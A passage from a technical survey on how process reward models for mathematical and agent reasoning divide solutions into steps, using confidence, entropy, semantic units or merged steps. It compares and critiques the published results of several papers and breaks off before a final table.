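On mathematics, Liu and colleagues compared their PRMs with the released versions of Math-Shepherd and ER-PRM, another open PRM. They tested solutions to GSM8K and MATH500 from the Mistral and Llama generators. ASPRM-L did best in three of the four settings, all except MATH500 with Llama solutions. Liu and colleagues point out that the other two PRMs had been trained on problems from the MATH test set, though not on the 500 in MATH500, which may have given them an advantage.

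Whether ASPRM leads depends on the base model. With 64 candidates per problem, on problems apparently from GSM8K, ASPRM-L reached 90.45% and the Llama version of ER-PRM reached 88.70%. Among the PRMs built on Mistral, the line-break PRM, Math-Shepherd, was slightly ahead of ASPRM-M, with 86.50% to 85.82%. Each PRM used its usual scoring positions for these results, and a separate test changed those positions.

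The base model made a large difference on GSM-Symbolic, a harder variant of GSM8K. ASPRM-L picked correct solutions for 51.56% of problems and ASPRM-M for 37.88%, although both were trained on the same solutions with the same boundaries and labels. That gap of nearly 14 points is far larger than the differences between the rival PRMs on GSM8K. The rivals also differ in training problems, generating models and labelling methods, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the cuts.

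When Liu and colleagues instead trained Mistral on solutions from the Llama generator, its accuracy at picking among Mistral's GSM8K solutions fell from 85.82% to 83.40%. Changing the generator changes the boundaries, the text and the rollout labels together, so it is unclear which of these changes caused the drop.

For code, Liu and colleagues collected LeetCodeDataset, a set of programming problems with 175 reserved for testing. The generator solved 26.28% of the test problems with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Choosing from 64 samples with ASPRM-D raised this to 37.71%, or 66 problems. As the number of samples grew, ASPRM-D maintained its performance better than the baseline, an ORM trained on the same data with only the final label. ASPRM-L, trained only on mathematics, solved 60 problems when also choosing from 64 samples, so much of the ability to pick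 good programs did not depend on cuts in code.

The code experiment therefore supports using intermediate labels rather than a single final one. It does not include a PRM trained on steps split at line breaks, even though the argument against line breaks is strongest for code.

### The cost of building the data

Liu and colleagues report a reduction of more than 30% in construction costs compared with existing open PRMs. For mathematics, they put their cost at under 70% of Math-Shepherd's or ER-PRM's. This is partly because they used one model to write and complete the solutions, where Math-Shepherd used several, and ran 8 rollouts per step, where ER-PRM ran 16. A line-break PRM could do both without changing its boundaries.

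The cuts themselves save more rollouts in code. An average LeetCode answer in the training set has 14.4 lines, but AdaptiveStep divides it into 5.69 steps, so it needs about 40% as many rollouts as a rule that labels every line. The slides give this fraction as one third. Grouping lines in blocks of two or three would save a similar number of rollouts. To improve on such blocks, confidence-based cuts need to make each label more informative, which a count of labels can't measure.

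### Guiding a solution token by token

Liu and colleagues also tested their PRMs in guided decoding, where the PRM chooses the next token whenever the generator's confidence is low. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Problems and generator | Greedy | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | ASPRM-L | ASPRM-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral | 77.10 | 75.66 | 75.13 | 79.53 | 77.33 |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.80 | 81.73 | 81.58 | 83.47 | 82.56 |
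| MATH500, Mistral | 25.00 | 27.60 | 27.80 | 28.60 | 26.80 |
| MATH500, Llama | 38.80 | 41.00 | 38.60 | 42.00 | 41.20 |

The headline gains of 3.15% on GSM8K and 14.4% on MATH500 are relative improvements for the Mistral generator, equal to 2.43 and 3.60 percentage points. The MATH500 gain looks large because the generator solved only a quarter of the problems to begin with. It solved 18 more out of 500. The gains reported for code, 6.54% on LeetCodeDataset and 3.70% on LiveCodeBench, are also relative. They equal 1.72 and 0.71 points, and the LeetCodeDataset gain is three more problems out of 175.

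This is still the best evidence for AdaptiveStep. Both of its PRMs improved on greedy decoding in all four maths settings, while the two rival PRMs lowered accuracy in five of their eight results. AdaptiveStep mostly keeps its advantage when the PRMs share a base model. ASPRM-L beat ER-PRM, which is also based on Llama, in all four settings, and ASPRM-M beat Math-Shepherd, which is also based on Mistral, in three of the four.

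The test favours PRMs trained on confidence cuts because it requires scores in the middle of sentences, at the kind of token where AdaptiveStep collects its labels, while line-break PRMs were trained to score the ends of lines. This is a good reason to train on such positions if the PRM will guide decoding in this way, but the result is weaker evidence that the PRM judges whole steps better. Liu and colleagues also say the method adds no inference overhead, which is hard to accept when a second model of 7 or 8 billion parameters has to run at every uncertain token.

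### Later tests and longer solutions

No independent team seems to have retrained these PRMs and published the comparison. AIMS's *AdaptiveStep candidate pools*, a page in a Stanford database, reuses the released candidate solutions, but its tables record only whether each solution was correct, not how well a reward model chooses among them.

Lu and colleagues also use the confidence signal for preference training. They find the point in a solution where the model was least confident and have ASPRM-L score the eight most probable next tokens. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens each start a new branch, and they train the model to prefer the branch that starts with the higher-scoring token. They compared this with Step-DPO, an existing method whose training pairs come from stronger models or human annotators. Their method did better for all five models on GSM8K, but for only two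 of the five on MATH.

One of their experiments comes closer to isolating the boundaries. They took the existing Step-DPO data and shortened the passages at low-confidence points instead of keeping the original steps:

| Model | Test set | Original steps | Confidence cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 84.8 | 84.4 |
| MetaMath-Llama-8B | MATH | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.1 |
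| Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 54.6 | 54.5 |

Confidence cuts gave no improvement and may have done slight harm. Lu and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence is a better guide to its own text than to a stronger model's. This is plausible and would limit the technique. Researchers can recover missing probabilities by running old solutions through a new model, but the cuts would then mark where the new model has low confidence, which may not be where the writer was unsure. The experiment also shortened the training passages and didn't train a PRM, so it is only indirect evidence about AdaptiveStep.

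The original experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 that wrote short solutions. Cutting at 2% of tokens would split a 9,000-token solution from a recent reasoning model at 180 places and require 1,440 rollouts, at eight per cut. A lower percentage would require fewer rollouts, but the choice of percentage would then matter even more.

*Believe Your Model* (2026) describes a related problem with entropy, another measure of uncertainty. Its method checks a model's confidence at each step as the model solves a problem. Cutting only at high-entropy tokens made the steps too short, so the researchers added a minimum length of 200 tokens, about as long as an entire solution in the AdaptiveStep data. For their own method, they preferred to cut at double line breaks, which they thought better preserved a paragraph's logic.

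## Cutting and branching where entropy is high

Confidence depends on which token the model happened to write, while *entropy* depends on the probabilities of all the tokens it could have written at that position. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{v=1}^{V} p_v \log p_v$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as more tokens become plausible. The two measures can disagree about where to cut:

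| Probabilities of the possible next tokens | Entropy in nats | Confidence, depending on the token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.4, 0.35 or 0.25 |
| Three equal options | 1.10 | 0.33 |

In the top row, AdaptiveStep would cut whenever the sampler drew the unlikely token. An entropy rule would not, because the entropy is 0.33 whichever token the sampler draws.

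Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Modeling with Entropy-Driven Uncertainty*, set their entropy threshold at 1.0. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69, so a position where two tokens hold nearly all the probability never becomes a boundary, even if those tokens are a plus and a minus sign. Janet's solution goes wrong at such a choice. But a harmless choice between "So", "Therefore" and "Thus", with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, has an entropy of 1.08 and triggers a cut. Synonyms can therefore still trigger cuts after a switch from confidence to entropy, and a real decision between two operations can be missed.

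These figures assume natural logarithms, the default in most machine-learning software, because Cao and colleagues do not state the base. With base 2, an even choice between two tokens would have an entropy of exactly 1.0.

Entropy also takes more data to compute than confidence, which needs only one probability per token. Researchers often use only the 20 most probable tokens, which common inference software can return. *InfoDensity* (2026), a paper on shortening model reasoning, defends this as a close approximation because the top 20 hold almost all the probability when the model is confident. The approximation is weaker at uncertain positions, which are the ones that matter for cutting. If 5% of the probability is spread evenly over 500 further tokens, they add 0.46 nats to the entropy, nearly half of a threshold of 1.0.

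### Growing a tree of solutions

Liu and colleagues cut solutions into steps after the model had finished them. Cao and colleagues, at Huawei, measure entropy while the model is writing and branch the solution at each boundary. They call the method EDU-PRM, where EDU stands for "entropy-driven uncertainty".

The model starts a solution with greedy decoding. When the entropy at a position exceeds the threshold, it starts two branches, one with the most probable token and one with the second most probable. Each branch continues greedily until its next high-entropy position, where it branches again. Cao and colleagues found that branching at certain mathematical symbols often produced faulty text, so they put those symbols on a list, which they call a "whitelist", and forbid branching at them however high the entropy.

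The result is a binary tree. The text between one fork and the next is a fragment, which serves as a step, and every path from the root to a leaf is a complete solution. Here is an invented tree for Janet's music lessons, where the correct answer is 1,040:

```
A (3/5) ─┬─ B (2/2) ─┬─ D: 1,040, correct
         │           └─ E: 1,040, correct
         └─ C (1/3) ─┬─ F: 1,040, correct
                     └─ G (0/2) ─┬─ H: 13,520, wrong
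                                 └─ I: 13,520, wrong
```

Fragment A might work out the weekly cost of each instrument. Fragment B begins "The difference is", and both of its continuations reach 1,040. Fragment C begins "Now we compute the cost" and continues with either F, which subtracts, or G, which adds.

A fragment's label is the share of correct answers among the leaves below it. Three of the five leaves under A are correct, so A gets 0.60. B gets 1, C gets 0.33 and G gets 0. The leaf fragments D, E and F get 1, and H and I get 0. This is the soft estimate again, computed from the leaves instead of separately sampled rollouts.

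EDU-PRM specifies whether the uncertain token starts or ends a step, which was unclear in AdaptiveStep. The parent fragment ends before the token, and each child starts with one of the options. The difference between the labels of children B and C therefore reflects what followed from choosing one token over the other.

### What the tree saves and what it distorts

Every leaf contributes to the label of every fragment above it, so five completed solutions are enough to label the nine fragments in the small tree. Running eight rollouts from the end of each fragment, as Liu and colleagues do at their cuts, would take 72 completed solutions.

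The saving is just as large at full scale. Cao and colleagues obtained about 1.4 million training instances from 7,500 MATH training problems, with at most 120 solutions per problem. The first version of their paper divides these into 723,000 complete solutions labelled correct or incorrect and 682,000 fragments with soft labels. This split roughly fits the shape of the trees, since a binary tree with $n$ leaves has $n-1$ other fragments. The mathematics data for AdaptiveStep do not have many more labels, about 1.9 million, but they required some 15 million rollouts.

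The drawback is that many labels rest on very little evidence. More than half of the fragments in any such tree are leaves, and each leaf's label comes from a single outcome. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, removes the sampling noise from that outcome, but one greedy continuation can't show how often the model would succeed from the same point.

Fragments higher in the tree have more leaves below them, but their labels are biased estimates of the prefix value because the tree gives the second most likely token a branch even when its probability is low. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 and always leads to the right answer, the second has 0.1 and never does, and many other tokens share the remaining 0.3. If neither branch forks again, one of the two leaves is correct and the label is 0.5. Under ordinary sampling, the success rate would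 be between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the other tokens.

A branch that forks often has more leaves, so it also counts for more. In the example, C gets 0.33 because G forked once more before failing. If each child counted equally, C would get 0.50 and A would get 0.75. Extra forks over the wording of a passage that will fail anyway can therefore lower the labels of everything above it.

A limit on the number of leaves may also affect where the boundaries fall. A balanced tree with 120 leaves has only about seven forks on each path. If the model forks whenever it can, it may reach the limit early in the solution and leave the rest as one long fragment. Cao and colleagues mapped the forks in the first fifth of the solutions and found that lower thresholds cause earlier forks. Forks also came earlier on OlympiadBench than on MATH, although errors in hard problems can occur at any point.

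### Training on the labels

The PRM reads a solution up to the end of a fragment and predicts one of two special tokens, for "positive" and "negative". It is trained with cross-entropy over the two tokens. The label can be a fraction, so a score of 0.33 would minimize the loss for fragment C. Like other PRMs trained on rollout labels, EDU-PRM learns to predict success, and its predictions include the biases of the tree.

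The headline claim in the first version of Cao and colleagues' paper is a 98% reduction in "query cost". This figure compares numbers of problems. Cao and colleagues used 7,500, while Zhang and colleagues used 500,000 to train their PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. EDU-PRM also uses fewer labels than Zhang and colleagues' filtered data, which contain 1.5 million solutions with labels on each step, but that reduction is much smaller than 98% unless those solutions have dozens of steps each. Using few problems is also an advantage where problems with known answers are scarce.

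### How well the PRM recognises correct solutions

Cao and colleagues trained PRMs with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters and tested them on solutions from ProcessBench: 400 from GSM8K, 1,000 from MATH and 1,000 from OlympiadBench. Half of the solutions in each set are correct, so guessing scores 50%. Accuracies are in per cent:

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-PRM, 72B | 94.2 | 88.4 | 77.2 |
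| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 96.0 | 87.8 | 79.8 |
| EDU-PRM, 7B | 55.2 | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 88.8 | 82.4 | 74.1 |

This accuracy measures whether the PRM correctly judged the whole solution as right or wrong, not whether it found the first error, which is what ProcessBench was designed to test. A PRM that passed every line of Janet's solution except "The answer is: 13520" would get full credit here but none in the usual ProcessBench test, because the mistake is the addition in line 4. An earlier revision of the paper said the test also covered the position of errors, but the current one mentions only overall correctness. The F1 scores reported with these accuracies, such as 0.882 on MATH, are also for whole solutions, so they can't be compared with the ProcessBench F1 of 78.3 that Zhang and colleagues report for their 72B model.

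An ORM could be tested in the same way, and about half of EDU-PRM's training instances are the kind that an ORM learns from. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether entropy puts boundaries in useful places. They do show that 7,500 problems can be enough to train a large model to recognise correct solutions about as well as a leading PRM. EDU-PRM's lead of 0.6 points on MATH amounts to six solutions, which could easily be due to chance, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is ahead on the other two sets.

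The smaller 7B model's results are close to guessing. It accepted only 12.5% of the correct solutions from GSM8K, 13% from MATH and about 4% from OlympiadBench. The solutions it did accept were usually correct, with a precision of 96% on MATH. The low acceptance rates seem partly due to a badly placed cutoff, since a model can rank solutions sensibly and still score nearly all of them too low to pass.

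Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, and there the smaller model did less badly. With 64 solutions per problem on MATH, its picks were correct for 50.6% of problems, compared with 62.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. It also beat a PRM of the same size trained in the style of Math-Shepherd, at 46.2%. For the large models, the results with 64 solutions were:

| Reward model, 72B | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
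|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-PRM | 92.0 | 64.7 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 89.9 | 61.7 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM (an ORM) | 92.6 | 67.9 | 29.2 |

EDU-PRM picked better answers than the other PRM on all three sets. The ORM beat EDU-PRM on two of them, by more than three points on MATH, so a user who only wants to pick answers would have little reason to prefer EDU-PRM. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did slightly worse on MATH than its 7B version, which suggests that this test understates its ability.

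Cao and colleagues also trained a "Sample" version of EDU-PRM, apparently on sampled text instead of greedy text. At 72B it scored 76.4% on the MATH solutions, 12 points below the greedy version. If both versions use the same entropy rule, how the model continues after a boundary strongly affects the score, and a later comparison with other PRMs has to account for that.

### Forking to sample solutions more cheaply

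The tree can also supply the candidates for Best-of-N. Ordinary sampling generates every solution from the first word, while solutions in a tree share their openings. If each fragment in Janet's tree has 50 tokens, generating the whole tree takes 450 tokens, compared with 850 for generating its five solutions separately.

Cao and colleagues compared forking with ordinary sampling at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, and let their 72B PRM pick the answer:

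| Test set | Solutions per problem | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, forking | Tokens, ordinary | Tokens, forking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 4,338 | 2,988 |
| MATH | 64 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 34,623 | 23,546 |
| OlympiadBench | 8 | 25.5 | 26.7 | 6,591 | 3,749 |
| OlympiadBench | 64 | 30.2 | 33.2 | 52,848 | 30,524 |

Forking reduced the average number of tokens per problem by 31–32% on MATH and 42–43% on OlympiadBench, with accuracy at least as high. The paper also gives total token counts that imply a saving of more than 80% on MATH, but its totals for forking are identical for both benchmarks and do not match the averages, so the averages are safer to rely on.

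Some of the accuracy gain on OlympiadBench comes from greedy decoding. With one solution per problem there is nothing to fork, and the greedy solution was right 20.2% of the time, compared with 14.2% for a high-temperature one. On MATH, greedy and high-temperature decoding were about equal at one solution, so the gain of 2.6 points at 64 solutions is better evidence for forking.

A variant uses the PRM to prune branches with low scores as the tree grows. With a cutoff of 0.3 and at most 16 branches, it reached 59.7% accuracy on MATH using 3,415 tokens, which was more accurate than eight ordinary solutions and used fewer tokens. Raising the cutoff to 0.4 lowered accuracy to 56.0%, presumably because the PRM discarded branches that would have led to correct answers.

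### The choice of threshold

In the appendix, Cao and colleagues vary the entropy threshold from 0.8 to 2.4, with at most eight branches per problem. A selection of the results with the 72B PRM:

| Threshold | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | OlympiadBench accuracy | OlympiadBench tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 3,047 | 26.9 | 3,973 |
| 1.0 | 57.8 | 3,012 | 26.5 | 3,961 |
| 1.4 | 57.1 | 2,927 | 26.9 | 4,030 |
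| 1.8 | 54.4 | 2,650 | 25.4 | 4,013 |
| 2.0 | 51.1 | 2,082 | 26.7 | 3,924 |
| 2.4 | 49.4 | 1,880 | 25.7 | 3,576 |

This ablation changes where the generating model branches when it writes candidates, and it supports a threshold near 1.0 for generating candidates on MATH. It does not retrain the PRM on differently segmented data, so the best threshold for training labels remains an open question.

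The decline on MATH probably has more to do with the number of forks than with their position. At a high threshold, many easier problems have too few uncertain positions to produce eight branches, so the PRM has fewer candidates to choose from. The falling token count fits this explanation. On OlympiadBench, the token count and accuracy hardly changed between thresholds of 0.8 and 2.0, although the forks must have moved.

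Forking only at the most uncertain positions can be worse than not forking at all. At a threshold of 2.0, the tree reached 51.1% on MATH with 2,082 tokens per problem, while four ordinary solutions reached 53.9% with 2,146 tokens. This suggests that very high entropy does not reliably mark the decisive moments in a solution, where forks should be most valuable.

### Split equations and access to the model

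Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) object in *TRACES* that such cuts often split steps between equations and require access to the model's internals. They are criticizing AdaptiveStep, which they describe as entropy-based, but both objections also apply to EDU-PRM. They don't report how many equations are split, but Liu and colleagues found that about a fifth of AdaptiveStep's cuts fall in formulas, which makes the first objection plausible.

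How much it matters that a cut splits an equation depends on how the steps are used. Belkhiter and colleagues train a small classifier to tag each step with its role, such as "Verification" or "Definition Recall", so that they can stop a model once it has its answer and is only checking it. Half an equation has no clear role to tag. A PRM, however, can still use the first half when it scores the second, and it may learn the most from cuts inside formulas. People who have to check the labels will also prefer whole equations.

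Belkhiter and colleagues split solutions into steps at double line breaks instead. They consider dynamic segmentation interesting but too resource-intensive for now. Their rule also has a drawback, because it divided one model's solutions to AIME problems into an average of 469 steps.

EDU-PRM's list of forbidden symbols partly addresses the first objection by preventing forks at those symbols, but a digit or a variable in the middle of an equation can still start a branch. *TreeAdv* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that also forks where entropy is high, has a similar list covering whitespace, brackets and LaTeX commands, on the grounds that forks there seldom lead to meaningfully different solutions.

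*Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) takes the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, keeps only those that signal a transition, such as "thus" or "however", and aligns the cuts with sentence boundaries, with a minimum distance between them. This should prevent most cuts inside equations. But it also makes the method much closer to splitting at a fixed mark, because every cut is now at a sentence boundary and entropy only decides which boundaries to use. The method can no longer cut at an uncertain digit inside a calculation, where a wrong number might first appear.

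The objection about access is harder to answer. The top-20 approximation needs a short list of probabilities rather than the full distribution, but some commercial services don't provide even that. EDU-PRM must also make the model continue from its second most likely token, so it can't cut a solution that already exists.

Cutting at high-entropy points without branching can work on existing text if another model supplies the probabilities, but it then has the same drawback as confidence-based cutting of such text. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cuts chat responses this way, then learns segment rewards from preferences between whole responses. *PRPO* (2026) cuts at spaced-out entropy peaks and uses a PRM to score the segments during reinforcement learning.

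## Cutting at units of meaning

A model's uncertainty can be high in the middle of a calculation and low where one piece of reasoning ends and the next begins. Some researchers therefore place boundaries based on the solution's content. They think a step should be a complete reasoning move, such as working out a quantity, checking a result or giving up on an approach. A move may take one line or ten, and a language model can learn to find where it ends by reading the solution. This method needs only the text, not token probabilities.

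Dividing Janet's solution by meaning might put the plan and the two weekly costs in one step, the filler sentence and the mistaken addition in another, and the yearly total in a third. The filler sentence then gets no label of its own, and the mistaken addition is the only substantive part of its step. The confidence cuts had put that addition in the same step as a correct product.

### Re-division by a language model

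Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, train a PRM for long solutions in which the generating model makes mistakes and later corrects them. They argue that double line breaks divide such text into too many steps and separate sentences that belong together. Their alternative has three stages:

1. Replace every line break in a solution with a space.
2. Have a language model insert new boundaries. It should keep related sentences together (cohesion) and make each step a distinct unit of reasoning (independence), while keeping the number and length of steps under control.
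3. Fine-tune a generator, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 2,000 solutions divided in this way, so that it writes its own separators between steps.

After the third stage, new solutions from this generator don't need a separate segmentation model. On AIME 2024, solutions averaged 12,908 tokens and 25.8 steps, or about 500 tokens per step. Splitting at double line breaks, as Belkhiter and colleagues did, gave 469 steps for another model. At eight rollouts per step, 25.8 steps require about 200 rollouts, while 469 require about 3,750. The token-counting rule of Li and colleagues also gives similarly long steps, so most of the saving comes from step length, and a segmentation model only adds a better choice of where steps end.

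Yang and colleagues have OpenAI's o1 model label a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Neither rule covers a step that makes a mistake and fixes it a few sentences later, which can easily happen in 500 tokens.

When choosing among 64 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a correct one for 81.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On AIME 2024 it tied with Math-Shepherd at 26.7%, or 8 problems out of 30. When tested on the individual steps of 800 solutions, it reached an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the next best PRM. This F1 combines precision and recall over all steps, so it isn't comparable with ProcessBench F1. The 800 solutions came from the same generator as the training data, which gave their PRM an advantage over PRMs trained on shorter steps.

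These results don't show how much the boundaries contributed. Yang and colleagues trained a comparison PRM on rollout labels, and with 64 candidates it scored 76.0% on MATH500, compared with 78.6% for theirs. Both PRMs used the same training solutions, split into the same steps, so the gain came from the labels. Another ablation removed the steps after the first error, which lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 78.0%. Adding more solutions to make up for the lost labels brought it back to 79.2%.

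One test did change the boundaries, though only at the scoring stage. A small DeepSeek model wrote solutions to the AIME 2024 problems, and Yang and colleagues kept ten per problem, at most two of them correct. Their PRM picked a correct solution for 50.0% of problems when they split the text at double line breaks and for 53.3% when they split it at words such as "reconsider", a difference of one problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best of the other models, scored 33.3% and 36.7% with the same splits. The new PRM therefore kept its lead without the kind of steps it was trained on. These results don't show that boundaries are unimportant, because Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the last score alone.

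### Deciding which line breaks count

A small classifier can find step boundaries without a full language model. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one for *Language Matters*, which studies how models reason in different languages and doesn't build a PRM. They wanted to count how often a solution sets a subgoal, backtracks or checks its work, so they first had to divide the text into steps.

GPT-4o divided 3,304 solutions from eight sources into steps, which cost about $35. ModernBERT-large, a text classifier, was then trained on 70% of these. It reads a solution in which a special marker replaces each line break and decides whether each marker begins a new step or continues the current one. One training run took about four hours on a consumer graphics card.

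On the other 30% of the solutions, the classifier reached an F1 of about 96%. This score measures agreement with GPT-4o's cuts, so it doesn't show whether people would cut in the same places. It may also be slightly too high, since Tam and colleagues used the same solutions to choose the training settings. Still, the result shows that a small model can reproduce a large model's segmentation with little compute.

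The classifier can remove boundaries from a line-break division but can't add any. It could join a line ending in "we get:" to the formula below it, which would fix one of the faults in the *PDCR* examples. It couldn't separate an observation from an inference on the same line, or divide a solution written as a single paragraph. Yang and colleagues' re-division can do both, but it discards the original layout before passing the text to the language model, and in mathematics the layout often indicates where one move ends.

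### Merging neighbouring steps

Another approach is to train the PRM on merged steps as well as the original ones. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, noticed that consecutive steps in PRM training data often repeat the same point. They slide a window along the solution, merge all the steps inside it whether or not they repeat each other, and give the merged step the label of its last original step. The PRM trains on the widest windows first and on the original steps last.

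Their example is a solution with seven steps. Steps 1 to 3 are correct but repetitive, step 4 is wrong, steps 5 and 6 are correct, and step 7 gives a wrong answer. The paper doesn't spell out what happens to leftover steps at the end. If they form a shorter window, the rule produces these labels:

| Window size | Merged steps and their labels |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1–4 wrong, 5–7 wrong |
| 3 | 1–3 right, 4–6 right, 7 wrong |
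| 2 | 1–2 right, 3–4 wrong, 5–6 right, 7 wrong |
| 1 | 1, 2 and 3 right, 4 wrong, 5 and 6 right, 7 wrong |

(The paper calls steps 1–4 negative but prints a plus sign beside them, apparently by mistake.)

A window of three happens to join exactly the three repetitive steps, but one more line at the start of the solution would have split them across two windows. It also labels steps 4 to 6 as correct although step 4 is wrong, because only the label of step 6 counts. A window of four puts three correct steps inside a merged step labelled wrong. Merging by count creates units of meaning only by luck, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that detecting redundant steps would be a more reasonable method.

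They tested the method on PRM800K's human labels, with two base models and three loss functions. Adding merged pairs improved average Best-of-N accuracy in all twelve comparisons on MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a modified version of GSM8K. Eleven of the gains were between 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points, and the twelfth was 3.4. Windows of two or three generally worked best. With a loss that ranks the steps of a solution against each other, a window of four gave no gain on GSM-Plus and lowered accuracy on MATH500.

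Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in Large Language Models*, merge steps only in pairs but let the pairs overlap. Their hierarchical reward model (HRM) trains on the original steps plus the merged pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and so on. They label a pair positive if its second step is positive, and negative if that step is negative or neutral. In the seven-step example, the pair 4–5 would be positive, which Wang and colleagues see as credit for recovering from an error. They stop at pairs because longer runs can mix positive, neutral and negative labels in many ways, which makes a consistent rule hard to define. Hu and colleagues' last-member rule avoids this difficulty by using only the last label.

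It is unclear why either kind of merging should help. When a PRM is trained on the merged step 4–5, its input is normally steps 1 to 5 and its target is the label of step 5, the same as for step 5 alone. The two training examples can differ only in the marker for where the step begins, if the input has one. Under an ordinary cross-entropy loss, merging therefore mostly repeats labels already in the data. Neither paper compares merging with training on extra copies of the original steps, which would be a useful control. With the ranking loss, merging also changes which steps are compared, which may be why that loss performed badly with a window of four.

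The largest reported gain from merging comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter reward models on PRM800K and used them to guide a 72-billion-parameter generator, sampling $N$ candidates for each step and keeping the one with the highest score. As $N$ rose from 2 to 24, accuracy with the HRM rose from 72.2% to 80.0%, while accuracy with an ordinary PRM fell from 70.0% to 57.7%. All the accuracies reported for this test set are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that it has only about 90 problems, but the gap at $N = 24$ is about 20 problems, too many to dismiss as sampling chance.

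But the ordinary PRM's decline may be particular to that training run. Wang and colleagues mention frequent numerical problems when training on PRM800K, and they don't report repeated runs. In a later experiment with automatic labels, the ordinary PRM also improved with more candidates, and the HRM's lead was much smaller. With 512 candidates, the HRM reached 73.6% on MATH500 and the PRM 68.8%. On GSM8K, they reached 92.6% and 91.8%, and the PRM was slightly ahead at some smaller values of $N$.

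Those automatic labels came from a search tree in which, as in EDU-PRM, a node's score is the share of correct solutions below it. Wang and colleagues merged a node with its parent and attached the result to the grandparent, which creates a new path without generating any text. The old parent's score is then averaged over one fewer child. With five or six children per node, this raises the variance of the average by 20–25%, which they regard as useful noise. Merging took about 30 minutes on an ordinary processor, while building the trees had taken some 2,457 GPU-hours, so if merging does help, it improves existing labels with very little extra computation.

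### Merging steps that have the same verdict

Segmentation usually comes before labelling, but *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) sets the final boundaries afterwards. One model divides a solution into provisional steps, and a judge model gives each step a verdict. Consecutive steps with the same verdict then become a single "thought", which gets one reward. With the verdicts in the seven-step example, the thoughts would be steps 1–3, step 4, steps 5–6 and step 7.

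If a solution's answer is correct, the judge decides whether each step is correct. If the answer is wrong, the judge instead checks whether the step's reasoning reappears in the short write-up that the model gives after thinking, and blames the step if it does. This is easier than checking the mathematics, but He and colleagues admit that it also penalises sound steps within a failed line of reasoning.

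The method's main advantage is that it still works when the provisional steps are too short. Splitting a correct step into two correct halves leaves the thoughts unchanged, so a model can't get extra reward by repeating a correct point. Steps that are too long remain a problem, because one verdict then covers both sound and faulty reasoning. A single mistaken verdict in the middle of a thought can also split it into three.

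He and colleagues used these thoughts as units of credit in reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 48.06% on five mathematics tests before training and 50.10% after training on 700 problems. Their own run with outcome rewards alone reached 49.64% after 4,250 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 67.23% with thought rewards and 65.34% without. The two methods also differed in how they filtered solutions and in one training penalty, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of thought rewards.

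The ablations remove the rewards for correct or incorrect solutions, replace the judge or change how often the model updates, but none compares thoughts with unmerged steps, so the value of merging is unknown. The choice of judge made little difference. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 33.12% with Qwen3-32B as the judge and 33.33% with Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the judge doesn't need to be a very strong model.

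### Grouping an agent's actions into subgoals

Agents that operate a computer raise a different segmentation problem. Such an agent looks at the screen, writes a short explanation of what it intends to do, and then clicks or types, often dozens of times in one task. The individual actions already have clear boundaries, but it is unclear how much of the surrounding activity a reward model should consider when it judges one of them. For example, opening a menu may look pointless until the agent changes the right setting three actions later.

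*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model as a "critic" after the agent has finished. The critic reads the task and the agent's written responses, then divides the agent's actions into consecutive groups, each with a named subgoal. Every action must belong to exactly one group. In one spreadsheet task, the groups were entering the first two values, a failed attempt to fill in the rest of the column automatically, and a second attempt that worked. Separating the two attempts prevents the later success from raising the scores of the earlier mistakes.

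Each action still gets its own reward, so the groups are not steps in the usual sense. The critic scores each action from 0 to 1 for how well it served the subgoal, and scores the group on the same scale for how well it served the whole task. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a good action gets a lower reward when its subgoal is less useful to the task. For example, an action that scores 0.8 in a group that scores 0.4 gets a reward of 0.32.

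Shang and colleagues also test the grouping by itself, which few of the studies on semantic boundaries do. They keep the same critic, Qwen3.6-27B, and change only how it groups the actions. The test is CUARewardBench, where people marked key actions as good or bad. All figures are percentages:

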